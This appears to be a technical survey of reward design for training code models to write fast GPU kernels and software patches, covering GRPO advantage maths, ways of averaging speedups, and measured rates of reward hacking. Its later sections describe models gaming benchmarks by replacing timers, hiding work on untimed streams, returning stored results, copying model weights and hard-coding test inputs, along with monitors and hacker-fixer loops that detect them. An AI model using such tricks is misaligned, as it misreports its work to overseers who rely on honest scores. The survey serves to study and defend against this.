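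Suppose a wrong kernel leads to a correct one at the baseline's speed and then to one twice as fast. Under Kevin's formula of 0.3 plus the speedup, those two score 1.3 and 2.3. The wrong kernel earns 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 2.3, or about 0.89, which is more than the 0.8 for a correct final kernel at half the baseline's speed. That order makes sense here because the wrong kernel led to better ones, whereas a kernel that only compiles and doesn't lead to a correct one earns nothing.

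### When only one program succeeds

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel much of the reward formula's effect. This is clearest when one program in a group earns a reward R and all the others earn 0, because the size of R then cancels out.

In a group of G programs, the mean is R/G, so the successful program lies R(G − 1)/G above it. The standard deviation is

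√[((R − R/G)² + (G − 1)(R/G)²) / G] = R√(G − 1) / G

The advantage is the first quantity divided by the second:

advantage = [R(G − 1)/G] / [R√(G − 1)/G] = √(G − 1)

When only one sample in a group succeeds, its reward R cancels out of its advantage. In a group of eight with seven zeros, the success has an advantage of √7, about 2.65, whether its reward is 1 or 18, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38. Some software calculates the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of the group size G, which lowers the success's advantage to 2.47, but the advantage still doesn't depend on R.

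A cap or a logarithm therefore makes no difference here. An honest kernel that matches the baseline, a copy of the baseline and a timer exploit with a false speedup of 18 would each get the same advantage as the only success in its group. If four of the eight programs succeed with equal rewards, each has an advantage of only 1, so GRPO reinforces a lone success more than two and a half times as strongly as a success on this easier task.

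This supports Baronio and colleagues' explanation that their smaller model learned to copy PyTorch code because the tasks were too hard for it, so the copies were probably the only programs with a positive reward. Their single-attempt training compared 16 kernels per task, so a hack that was the only kernel with a positive reward would have an advantage of √15, about 3.9. A hack can therefore take over even with a small false speedup, as long as honest attempts fail.

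The same calculation applies to credit for failures. Suppose that, under Jing and colleagues' reward, seven of eight programs crash and earn 0.05, while the eighth returns a wrong answer and earns 0.10. Standard GRPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of √7, the same as a lone correct program would get. This large advantage is useful if wrong answers are a step towards correct ones, but it could produce the behaviour Baronio and colleagues saw when they rewarded kernels for compiling.

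Neither Chambon and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, a lone success then has an advantage of 0.875 if its reward is 1 and 15.75 if its reward is 18. This avoids inflating small rewards, but large ones keep their full effect, so a cap becomes important. Liu and colleagues also exclude each program's own reward from the average subtracted from it, which raises the advantage of a lone success with a reward of 1 from 0.875 to 1.

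A cap can help under standard GRPO too, as long as an honest program also succeeds. Suppose a group contains a false speedup of 18, an honest one of 2.5 and six failures. Without a cap, the advantages of the two successes are about 2.6 and 0, so the update barely reinforces the honest kernel. With a cap of 3, they are about 1.9 and 1.5, so training still reinforces the exploit but also reinforces the honest kernel.

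### CUDA-L1's clip at 1.5

Li and colleagues added a safeguard against very large rewards to CUDA-L1, which they call reward smoothing. It has two steps:

standardised reward = (reward − μ) / σ

smoothed reward = standardised reward, limited to the range from −1.5 to 1.5

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Li and colleagues chose 1.5 because they consider a 1.5× speedup over PyTorch significant. But the limit applies to the standardised reward, where 1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. This corresponds to a speedup of 1.15× if the rewards have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and 9× if they have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.

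The stated reason would make sense for a cap on the speedup itself, but a cap of 1.5× would probably have been too low. The model would have had no direct incentive to go beyond 1.5×, and a quarter of CUDA-L1's final kernels reached 2.25× or more. A limit in standard deviations is a reasonable way to control outliers, but the number chosen needs a different justification.

The order of the steps also matters, because normalising after smoothing can undo the smoothing. Li and colleagues describe smoothing the rewards and then applying GRPO's usual normalisation within each group. Suppose μ and σ for the smoothing come from the same group of eight, with one success and seven failures. Smoothing reduces the success from 2.65 to 1.5 and leaves the failures at −0.38. Normalisation then raises the success back to 2.65, because one high value among seven equal lower ones always has an advantage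 of √7. The result would be the same if μ and σ came from a longer history of rewards, as long as the success still scored higher than the failures.

Smoothing also helps little in the group with speedups of 18 and 2.5 and six failures. After the second normalisation, the false speedup of 18 still has an advantage of about 2.6, and the advantage of the genuine speedup of 2.5 rises only from about 0 to 0.2. Applying the limit after GRPO's normalisation would keep every advantage at or below 1.5, but the genuine speedup would still have almost no advantage. Capping the speedup before any normalisation raises the genuine speedup's advantage more.

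The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also uses 1.5 in its HIP work, but explicitly as a number of standard deviations. To limit the effect of abnormal GPU timings, it clips any reward more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of the last 100 rewards. This can also reduce correctly measured rewards when success is rare. If 95 of the last 100 rewards were 0 and five were 1, the mean would be 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the upper limit would be about 0.38. A new correct kernel that should earn 1 would earn about 0.38, even with a perfectly accurate timer.

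## Averaging speedups over tests, runs and tasks

The formulas in the previous section start from a single speedup. But a harness runs each program on several tests and repeats each test, and a benchmark combines the results of hundreds of tasks. Each step needs an average, and the same measurements can give a large speedup or almost none depending on the type of average.

### Five ways to average

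Three of the common averages are means. For n speedups, s₁ to s_n, they are

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_n)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s_n)

The median is the middle speedup after sorting, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of speedups is even. The ratio of total runtimes is the baseline's total time over all tasks divided by the candidate's.

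Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and the baseline takes 10 milliseconds on each. A model leaves nine tasks unchanged and makes one 100 times faster, so the total time falls from 100 milliseconds to 90.1. The second column of the table gives the five averages for this result. The other columns give the averages if the model then changes one more thing.

| Average | Nine at 1×, one at 100× | Fastest task goes from 100× to 200× | An unchanged task goes to 2× | An unchanged task goes to 0.1× |
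|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.90 | 20.90 | 11.00 | 10.81 |
| Geometric mean | 1.58 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.26 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio of total runtimes | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.56 |

Training or search that maximises the arithmetic mean is likely to keep improving the task with the extreme speedup. Raising that speedup from 100× to 200× saves only 0.05 milliseconds but nearly doubles the score, while doubling the speed of an unchanged task saves 5 milliseconds and adds 0.1 to the score. Making a task ten times slower barely lowers the score.

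With the geometric mean, doubling the speed of any one of the ten tasks raises the score by the same 7%, so the best task to work on next is the one whose speed is easiest to double. The harmonic mean favours work on the tasks with the smallest speedups. The median stays at 1 until at least five tasks are faster than the baseline, and then depends only on the two middle speedups.

The ratio of total runtimes matches the harmonic mean here only because all ten tasks take equally long on the baseline. If the 100× task had taken 910 milliseconds on the baseline and the others 10 each, the total would have fallen from 1,000 milliseconds to 99.1, a ratio of about 10.1. Long tasks therefore dominate this measure, and the choice of input sizes determines how much weight each task gets.

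### What happens when the baseline changes

Suppose program A takes 10 milliseconds on one test and 5 on another, while program B takes 5 and 10. With A as the baseline, B's speedups are 2 and 0.5, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25. With B as the baseline, A's mean speedup is also 1.25. Each program appears to be 25% faster than the other, although both take 15 milliseconds in total.

The harmonic mean has the opposite fault. It gives 0.8 in both directions, so each program appears slower than the other. Only the geometric mean and the ratio of total runtimes give 1 in both directions.

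The same fault can reverse a ranking. In the next example, plain PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds on each of two tasks, and the compiler reduces the first to 2 milliseconds. Model X's kernels take 2 milliseconds on the first task and 10 on the second, and model Y's take 5 milliseconds on each.

| Average speedup | X over plain | Y over plain | X over compiled | Y over compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
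| Arithmetic mean | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Geometric mean | 2.24 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Ratio of total runtimes | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The arithmetic mean ranks X first when speedups are measured against plain PyTorch and Y first when they are measured against compiled PyTorch. The harmonic mean reverses both rankings. The geometric mean puts X ahead by 12% with any baseline, because the baseline's times cancel when one model's mean is divided by the other's. Philip Fleming and John Wallace recommended the geometric mean for benchmark results of this kind in 1986.

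The objection to the geometric mean is that it doesn't correspond to any time a user would wait. X has the higher geometric mean, but its kernels take 12 milliseconds in total and Y's take 10. *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup*, a 2024 article by Eeckhout, argues for the harmonic mean instead. When each task has the same baseline runtime, the harmonic mean equals the ratio of total runtimes. *SWE-fficiency* cites this article for its own choice of average.

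But total time depends on how often people run each task. If a user runs the first task five times for every run of the second, X needs 20 milliseconds and Y needs 30. If those frequencies are known, a weighted total is the most useful measure. The tasks in benchmarks such as KernelBench are not parts of one job, so they have no natural weights. This is the best argument for the geometric mean.

### Averaging repeated runs

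A harness also has to average repeated runs of one program on one input. Suppose the baseline always takes 10 milliseconds and a candidate takes 4, 4, 4, 4 and 20. The candidate's median time is 4 milliseconds, for a speedup of 2.5. Its mean time is 7.2 milliseconds, for a speedup of 1.39. The mean of the five per-run speedups is 2.1.

If the operating system caused the delay, 2.5 is the best estimate of the program's speedup. But if the program postpones work and does it on every fifth call, its users wait 36 milliseconds for five calls, and 1.39 is correct. A program can hide any amount of work from a median over single runs by doing it in fewer than half of them.

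*ACECode* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024), a method for training models to write fast and correct Python, averages each program's time over repeated runs before comparing it with a human solution. This counts postponed work in full, but one accidental delay can distort the result. CUDA-L1's reward, the median of seven bucket averages, is a compromise. A slow call every fifth round would lower all seven averages, and therefore the median. But Li and colleagues average ratios rather than times, so the program in the example would still score 2.1. Noise also adds a small upward bias to any average of ratios.

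### Several tests in one reward

Averaging matters most inside a reward, because the model can learn to exploit it. When a program receives a single average score for ten tests, the model can raise that score by trading speed on some tests for speed on others. An average over tasks in a published report is calculated after the programs are finished, so its main danger is misleading readers.

Suppose a program recognises the input shape of one test and runs that test 100 times faster, but the extra code makes the other nine tests take twice as long. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds per test, the program raises the total from 100 milliseconds to about 180. The arithmetic mean of its speedups is still 10.45, while the geometric mean is 0.85, the harmonic mean 0.56 and the median 0.5.

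Coding agents do write programs of this kind. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 102 tasks built from changes that sped up real software, such as the NumPy and pandas libraries. In one task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to speed up a NumPy function that pads text, and it added a shortcut that worked only for input arrays of matching shape. The agent sees one performance test but is scored on several, so a shortcut for the visible test may not speed up the others.

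Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for combining a task's tests because they found that agents could game the geometric mean. With speedups of 0.1 and 1000 on two tests, the geometric mean is 10, although one test has become ten times slower. The harmonic mean is 0.2. They also considered a geometric mean with a penalty for uneven results:

risk-adjusted mean = exp(μ − γσ²/2)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the log speedups, and γ sets the size of the penalty. They rejected this formula because a very large gain on a minor test would increase the variance and could lower the score, even if no test became slower.

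The harmonic mean limits what a program can gain from any one test. If nine of ten tests stay at 1×, even an infinite speedup on the tenth raises the score only to 10/9, about 1.11. The harmonic mean does not limit the gain from an exploit that works on every test, such as a false timer. If all ten speedups are 200×, all five averages are 200× too.

A slowdown on some inputs is not always a fault, though. *SWE-fficiency* cites a change that NumPy's maintainers accepted even though it added overhead for large arrays, because it helped with small ones, a common bottleneck. An unweighted harmonic mean could count such a change as a loss. Suppose that programs spend 90% of their time on small arrays, which become twice as fast, and 10% on large arrays, which become half as fast. The unweighted mean of 2 and 0.5 is 0.8. A harmonic mean with each test's share of the baseline time as its weight,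 w, gives

1 / Σ(w / s) = 1 / (0.9/2 + 0.1/0.5) ≈ 1.54

so the change is worthwhile. The harmonic mean is a sensible default for a reward, but it works better if the designer chooses weights that reflect actual use.

Separating tests from tasks still leaves an incentive to favor some tasks over others. One program can't sacrifice one task to gain on another, but training updates a single model that has to solve all of them. If the reward is the plain speedup, tasks that allow 100× gains can produce much larger updates than tasks that allow 1.5×, unless training rescales the rewards within each group, as standard GRPO does.

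### What a failed task counts as

The harmonic mean's sensitivity to slow results becomes a weakness when programs fail. Suppose that a model doubles the speed of nine tasks and fails the tenth, which the benchmark scores as 0.001. The harmonic mean is

10 / (9/2 + 1/0.001) = 10 / 1004.5 ≈ 0.01

Even if the nine successful programs ran 1,000 times faster than the baseline, the result would still be about 0.01, because the value assigned to the failure, which is purely a convention, determines the score.

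| Score for the failed task | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.87 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 1.80 | 1.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |

If a failure is scored as zero, the geometric mean is zero because one factor in the product is zero. The harmonic mean approaches zero as the failed score does. A benchmark that uses either mean therefore has to give failures a positive score or handle them some other way.

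GSO avoids the problem by using the harmonic mean only within a task. Shetty and colleagues count a task as solved if the agent's patch (set of edits) is correct and its speedup over the human expert's version is at least 0.95. The final score is the share of tasks solved, so each failure lowers the number solved by exactly one. The disadvantage is that a patch at 94% of the expert's speed counts the same as one that breaks the software. In their 2025 tests, Claude 4.0 wrote correct patches for about 70% of the tasks but solved fewer than 5% by this standard.

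*SWE-fficiency* uses the harmonic mean across its 498 tasks instead. Each task's score is the model's speedup divided by the expert's, so a model that makes the code 1.2 times faster when the expert made it 5 times faster scores 0.24. A patch that is empty or fails the tests is scored as if it left the code unchanged, which in this example gives 1/5, or 0.2. Task scores have a floor of 0.001, meant to stop a few scores near zero from dominating the average.

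Treating a failure as unchanged code makes sense for software maintenance, because maintainers would reject a broken patch and keep the old version. As a training reward, it would give a model no reason to prefer an empty patch to a broken one. It can also give a broken patch a higher score than a correct one that slows the code down. A correct patch that runs at 0.8 times the original speed would score 0.8/5, or 0.16, while a broken patch would score 1/5, or 0.2.

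The floor of 0.001 still leaves a few tasks with enormous influence. The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000×, so a model that leaves that code unchanged gets the floor score. If it matched the experts on all 497 other tasks, its total score would be

498 / (497 + 1/0.001) ≈ 0.33

An arithmetic mean would describe these tasks no better. That one case would bring the experts' arithmetic mean speedup to at least 500, while their harmonic mean is 2.64.

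GPT-5.2 beat the expert on more tasks than Claude 4.5 Opus (52% against 43%) but had a lower overall score (0.148 against 0.225). The two models failed a similar share of tasks, 11% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Claude. The overall scores imply that the reciprocals of the task scores add up to about 3,365 for GPT-5.2 and 2,213 for Claude, a difference of about 1,150. One task at the floor contributes 1,000, so a single extra floor score for GPT-5.2 could account for most of Claude's lead, although many moderately poor results could produce the same gap.

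The benchmark's designers chose a speedup ratio partly to reward models for surpassing experts, but the harmonic mean largely works against this aim. Each task on which GPT-5.2 beat the expert adds less than 1 to the sum of reciprocal speedups, which is 3,365. If the model's code had been infinitely fast on all of those tasks, its score would have risen only from 0.148 to about 0.16.

*SWE-fficiency* gave each model only one attempt at each task, which weakens its claim that differences in the ranking reflect ability and not noise. The paper bases this claim on repeated measurements that differ by less than 0.5%, but a second attempt that turned one floor score into a good result could move the total by far more than that.

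### CUDA-L1's mean and median

CUDA-L1's headline result is an arithmetic mean speedup of 3.12 over plain PyTorch on KernelBench's 250 tasks, with failures scored as zero. The median is 1.42, so the mean greatly overstates the speedup on a typical task.

The quartiles that Li and colleagues report show how much of the mean comes from the best results. A quarter of the kernels reached at most 1.17×, the next quarter at most 1.42× and the third at most 2.25×. Even if every kernel were at the top of its range, these three quarters would contribute only

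0.25 × (1.17 + 1.42 + 2.25) = 1.21

to the mean. The fastest quarter must contribute at least the other 1.91, or 61%, and average at least 7.6×. The fastest single kernel, at 120×, contributes 0.48 by itself.

The harmonic mean would be zero under the paper's rule, because one of the 250 programs failed. If that program counted as 1 instead, the harmonic mean would still be below 2, whatever the speedups within each quarter. The median and quartiles describe how CUDA-L1 did on most tasks, while the arithmetic mean mainly reflects the tasks with the largest speedups.

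The comparison between GPUs shows how unreliable such a mean can be. CUDA-L1 optimised its kernels for NVIDIA's A100, and Li and colleagues then ran the same kernels on other chips. The H100 had the highest mean speedup, 3.85, which they describe as exceptional performance. But its median was 1.32, below the A100's 1.42, and its first and third quartiles were also below the A100's.

The contradiction comes from one kernel, which reached 368× on the H100 and added nearly 1.5 to the mean there. Without the fastest kernel on each chip, the mean would be about 2.39 on the H100 and 2.65 on the A100. Apart from a few extreme results, the kernels therefore worked better on the A100, the chip for which CUDA-L1 had optimised them, as expected.

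### Averaging only the successes

Some evaluations leave failed programs out of the average speedup, which rewards a model for attempting only easy tasks. Suppose a model can always make one task three times as fast, and has a 50% chance of making a harder one 1.5 times as fast. If only correct programs count, attempting the easy task alone gives an average of 3. Attempting both gives 3 if the harder program fails and 2.25 if it works, so success on the harder task lowers the score.

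If both tasks always count and a missing or failed program scores zero, the incentive is to attempt both. That gives 1.875 on average, compared with 1.5 for the easy task alone. Leaving missing or failed tasks out of the average has the same effect as dropping timed-out tests from a reward, but for whole tasks.

The results Li and colleagues report for untrained models show how much the rule can matter. They asked each model for kernels for all 250 tasks and scored failures as zero. The means and the number of successes are enough to calculate what two other rules would have given.

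| Model | Correct programs | Failure counts as 0 | Failure counts as 1 | Failure left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 179 | 0.88 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| OpenAI o1 | 141 | 0.73 | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

For the same kernels, the ranking of DeepSeek-R1 and o1 depends on how failures are counted. R1 is clearly ahead when a failure counts as zero, the two are level within rounding when it counts as 1, and o1 leads when failures are left out. R1 solved 38 more tasks, but o1's correct kernels were faster on average, perhaps because the additional tasks R1 solved were harder to speed up.

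Counting a failure as 1 assumes that the user goes back to PyTorch whenever a kernel fails. Such a user would also go back when a correct kernel was slow, but the table still scores slow kernels below 1. Correct kernels from Llama and DeepSeek-V3 ran at only about 0.85 times the baseline's speed on average, so a failure scored better than a typical success, and Llama, with 68 correct programs, came out ahead of DeepSeek-V3, with 99. Giving every task at least 1, whether its kernel is broken or merely slow, would fix this in a report, but in a reward it would remove any penalty for wrong code.

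In their evaluation of ACECode, Yang and colleagues instead compare running times only on tasks that the model solved both before and after training. This prevents either version from looking faster because it solved easier tasks, but it excludes tasks that only one version solved, so the comparison needs a separate measure of correctness. They also report the share of tasks solved, which rose for all four models they trained.

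They also report the geometric mean of running times and the share of programs that became faster, rather than the arithmetic mean, which one very slow program can dominate. These two measures can rank models differently. After training, 72% of CodeQwen1.5's programs were faster, compared with 65% of WaveCoder's, but the geometric mean time fell by 5% for CodeQwen1.5 and 11% for WaveCoder.

Counting the programs that became faster can also make a negligible gain look substantial. For DeepSeekCoder, 61% of the compared programs became faster, but their geometric mean time fell by only 0.5%. The test set had about 160 tasks, and the original model solved 44% of them, so the comparison covered at most about 70 programs. If training had changed nothing, timing noise would have made roughly half of them appear faster.

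## How often hacking occurs and how well it is caught

Published rates of reward hacking in code range from under 1% of runs to 100%. They vary partly because the models and tasks differ. Researchers also define hacking differently and count it per run, per submission or per task, and some look for it more carefully than others.

### Hacks found by inspecting code

The most detailed count for GPU kernels comes from SOL-ExecBench. In March 2026, Lin and colleagues reported that its harness had rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking. Runtime checks flagged some of these, and a language model that read the source code flagged others.

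| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision than the task specifies | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on an untimed stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored result | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other exploits, such as background threads | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row is the remainder, assuming each submission appears only once. Lower precision is the largest category and also the most debatable, since KernelBench allows it as an optimisation. Without that category, the rate would be about 8%. The agents could also submit many times per task, so the same trick tried ten times on one task would count ten times.

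Shetty and Jain (2025) looked for hacks in GSO, the benchmark of speedups to real software libraries. Their tool, HackDetector, gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the human expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric for telling real improvement from gaming. GPT-5 judges each case several times, and the majority verdict becomes the label.

On average, HackDetector labelled 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. The correctness tests caught many of them, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed, and for o3 it was 30%. Some patches stored earlier results, some worked well only on the kinds of input in the tests, and some deleted features to save time. The hack rate fell as Shetty and Jain raised the required speedup, so the benchmark's threshold of 95% of the expert's speedup removes many of these patches from the final score.

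METR found hacking in 39 of o3's 128 runs (30.4%) on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and in 8 of its 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, which makes the function easier to bypass and may prompt the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the software around the model was different.

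All 39 hacks came from three tasks. o3 hacked in 6 of 24 runs when it had to write a fast kernel, in 12 of 28 when it had to build a system for solving contest problems in Rust, and in 21 of 21 when it had to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing language model further on new data. The faster script had to produce almost the same model weights as the original. A script can do this without any training by copying existing weights that match the target, which takes very little time.

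METR tried adding instructions to the prompt for the fine-tuning task. With the original prompt, o3's first response contained a plan to hack in 80% of 20 runs. The rate was still 80% when METR told o3 not to cheat, and 70% when it told o3 not to reward hack. It rose to 95% when METR asked o3 to use methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 runs, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%, so these differences may be due to chance.

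In a small replication on a port of the same task, a language model judge flagged o3 for hacking in all 10 runs. An explicit rule against copying the reference model did not help. A warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced the count to 3 of 10. That drop is unlikely to be chance, but the warning was one of several prompts tested, and the judge had been checked only quickly on a few examples.

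Newer models also hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one set of coding tasks. The review also describes Cursor's June 2026 audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. An auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

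### Gains that disappear on hidden tests

Researchers can also measure hacking without judging the code, by letting an agent optimise against visible tests and then checking whether its gains carry over to hidden tests that are closer to real use.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this method to three frontier models and five agent configurations, which repeatedly revise their programs in response to the score. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations improved the visible score without improving results on the hidden tasks. On ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems scored on solution quality, the share was 46.8%. The overall share rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

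This definition counts overfitting as hacking. An agent might write a real kernel but tune it to the one matrix size in the visible test, so that it is no faster at other sizes. That agent would get the same label as one that overwrites the timer. Neither delivers a general speedup, but only the second tampers with the measurement, and the two problems need different remedies.

Keeping the fastest of many noisy timings can produce the same pattern. With 5% noise, the best of 10 equally fast programs appears to gain about 8%, and the best of 100 about 13%. Noise could therefore explain some of the increase between 10 and 100 steps, particularly if small gains count.

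Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, extend the method to 30 larger programs, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features separately, while the hidden tests combine them. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and a hidden one might join them, group the rows and filter the groups. The score is

hacking gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

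Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference code. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

Ordinary mistakes can also produce a positive gap, although Zhao and colleagues attribute any such gap to gaming because the specification already requires every combination in the hidden tests. An honest programmer can easily write features that work separately and fail together. Less capable models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary mistakes. Counting such mistakes as hacking may be one reason studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites two reports in which more capable models mostly hacked more, and SpecBench,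 in which they had smaller gaps.

### A line of self-rewritten agents

In September 2026, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues reported a case in which hacking became less common (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). Their system, AIDE², rewrites the software that controls an AI research agent, including its search strategy and memory, while the agent's language model stays the same. AIDE² tests each new version on a set of tasks and keeps the version if its average score on hidden data beats the previous best. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

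The team then measured hacking on KernelBench, which it had not used to choose the agents. Each agent optimised kernels for speed in isolation, and the team inserted those kernels into programs that train neural networks. A kernel counted as a hack if it was more than 1.02 times as fast as the baseline in isolation and then either crashed in the training program or kept less than half of its speedup there. The hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the final version from step 85. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

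These percentages cover only 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the number of hacks fell from 21 to 12. If the combinations were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The final agent hacked in three fewer cases than the human-designed one, far too small a difference to show that it hacks less. The figures also describe a single line of agents, although the team completed two other runs.

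Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites caused the fall. Every prompt the final agent uses to request code says that a private test will score the solution and that the model should prefer robust methods, which might help. Another plausible cause is the selection rule, which used hidden scores on other tasks and so favoured agents whose gains held up on new data, although reducing hacking on kernels was never a goal of AIDE².

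### Why the rates are not comparable

The table sets out what some of these rates measure.

| Source | What counts as a hack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | An exploit flagged by runtime checks or a model judge | 14.5% of submissions |
| Shetty and Jain | A patch that passes the correctness tests but that a model judge calls gaming | 18% of attempts |
| METR | Cheating confirmed by a human reader, including failed attempts | 30.4% of o3's RE-Bench runs |
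| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | A visible gain without a hidden gain | 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations |
| Srikanth and colleagues | A speedup that mostly disappears in training, or a crash there | 32–55% of 38 combinations |

The measured rate of hacking can depend heavily on whether it counts every submission or only final answers. Suppose an agent submits 20 versions of a kernel, and the one version that overwrites the timer scores highest and becomes the final answer. The hacking rate is 5% if every submission is counted and 100% if only the final answer is. When hacks score well, the rate for final answers will usually be higher, because the agent keeps its highest-scoring submission.

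Detectors also make mistakes. If a detector catches a share d of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest programs, the flagged share is

flagged share = true rate × d + (1 − true rate) × f

which gives

true rate = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

The true rate of hacking in SOL-ExecBench could be higher or lower than the flagged share of 14.5%, because Lin and colleagues do not report what share of hacks the detector catches or what share of honest programs it wrongly flags. If it catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest programs, the true rate is about 11%, but if it catches 60% and wrongly flags 2%, the true rate is about 22%.

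### How well detectors work

EvilGenie, the benchmark of hard programming problems, is one of the few studies that compare detectors with each other and with human review. Gabor and colleagues tried to detect hacking with hidden tests, a language model judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection very little.

SpecBench's hidden tests revealed much more than EvilGenie's, probably because they combined features that the visible tests checked separately, while EvilGenie's came from the same pool as the visible ones. But even good hidden inputs miss an exploit that works on every input. For example, a program that overwrites the timer will look just as fast on hidden tests if the same vulnerable harness runs them. The evaluation then also needs a different way of measuring speed.

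HackDetector takes the majority of five GPT-5 verdicts, which reduces random errors. If each verdict had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. But repeated verdicts from one model are not independent, and if GPT-5 misjudges a trick once, it may do so every time. Shetty and Jain refined the system by checking hundreds of the hacks it had found, which reveals false alarms but not missed hacks.

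METR looked for suspicious runs by searching for unusually high scores and by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to read the transcripts. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose runs for human review. On one set of runs by an earlier Claude model, the transcript monitor found four of the five known hacks and the high-score search found three, including two that the monitor also found.

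The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many hacks both methods missed. If the methods worked independently, the monitor would catch the same share of all hacks as it did of those with high scores, which was two out of three. Its four hacks would then be two-thirds of the total:

estimated total = 4 × 3 / 2 = 6

That suggests one undiscovered hack, but the estimate is very uncertain because there are so few cases. If both methods miss subtle hacks, the true total is higher. METR says its counts may be significant underestimates.

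False alarms matter most where hacking is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. At RE-Bench's hacking rate of about 30%, it would flag 270 of 1,000 runs correctly and 35 wrongly, so 89% of its flags would be right. At HCAST's rate of 0.7%, it would flag about 6 runs correctly and 50 wrongly, so only 11% of its flags would be right.

During CUDA-L1's training, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to check a kernel's code for hacking when its reward jumped sharply. They also kept a database of known hacks and gave the model the three cases most similar to the new kernel. They reported that the model identified hacking more than 60% of the time. The database should help it recognise variations on known hacks, but is less helpful for new ones. A hack with a modest false speedup may also never trigger the check.

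A detector that catches 60% of hacks is weak protection when a model can keep trying. If each hack has an independent 40% chance of escaping detection, at least one of five will get through about 92% of the time. A search that keeps the highest-scoring attempt may then select that hack.

Monitors can also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. METR built a classifier to do this, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random cases from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about reward hacking. Ten random cases are too few to estimate how many hacks the classifier missed, because even if all ten were clean, a quarter of the remaining queries could still involve hacking.

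Asking the agent to criticise its own work has had mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tests a self-criticism prompt that appears at random or when the visible score jumps. The prompt reduced hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and increased hacking in some settings.

### Hacker-fixer loops

Developers can also search for exploits and repair the harness before training begins. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes how language models can do this in three roles. A hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task, a fixer changes the harness to block the exploit, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

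The team first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work through the command line. Models hacked 323 of them, or 16%. The models had instructions to look for exploits, so this figure measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often models hack unprompted.

On KernelBench, the loop used Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer and let the hacker read the harness's code. Fixers working on different tasks shared their repairs. The team then tested the result with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see the harness.

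| KernelBench test with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with hints about publicly known exploits | 62% succeed | 0% |
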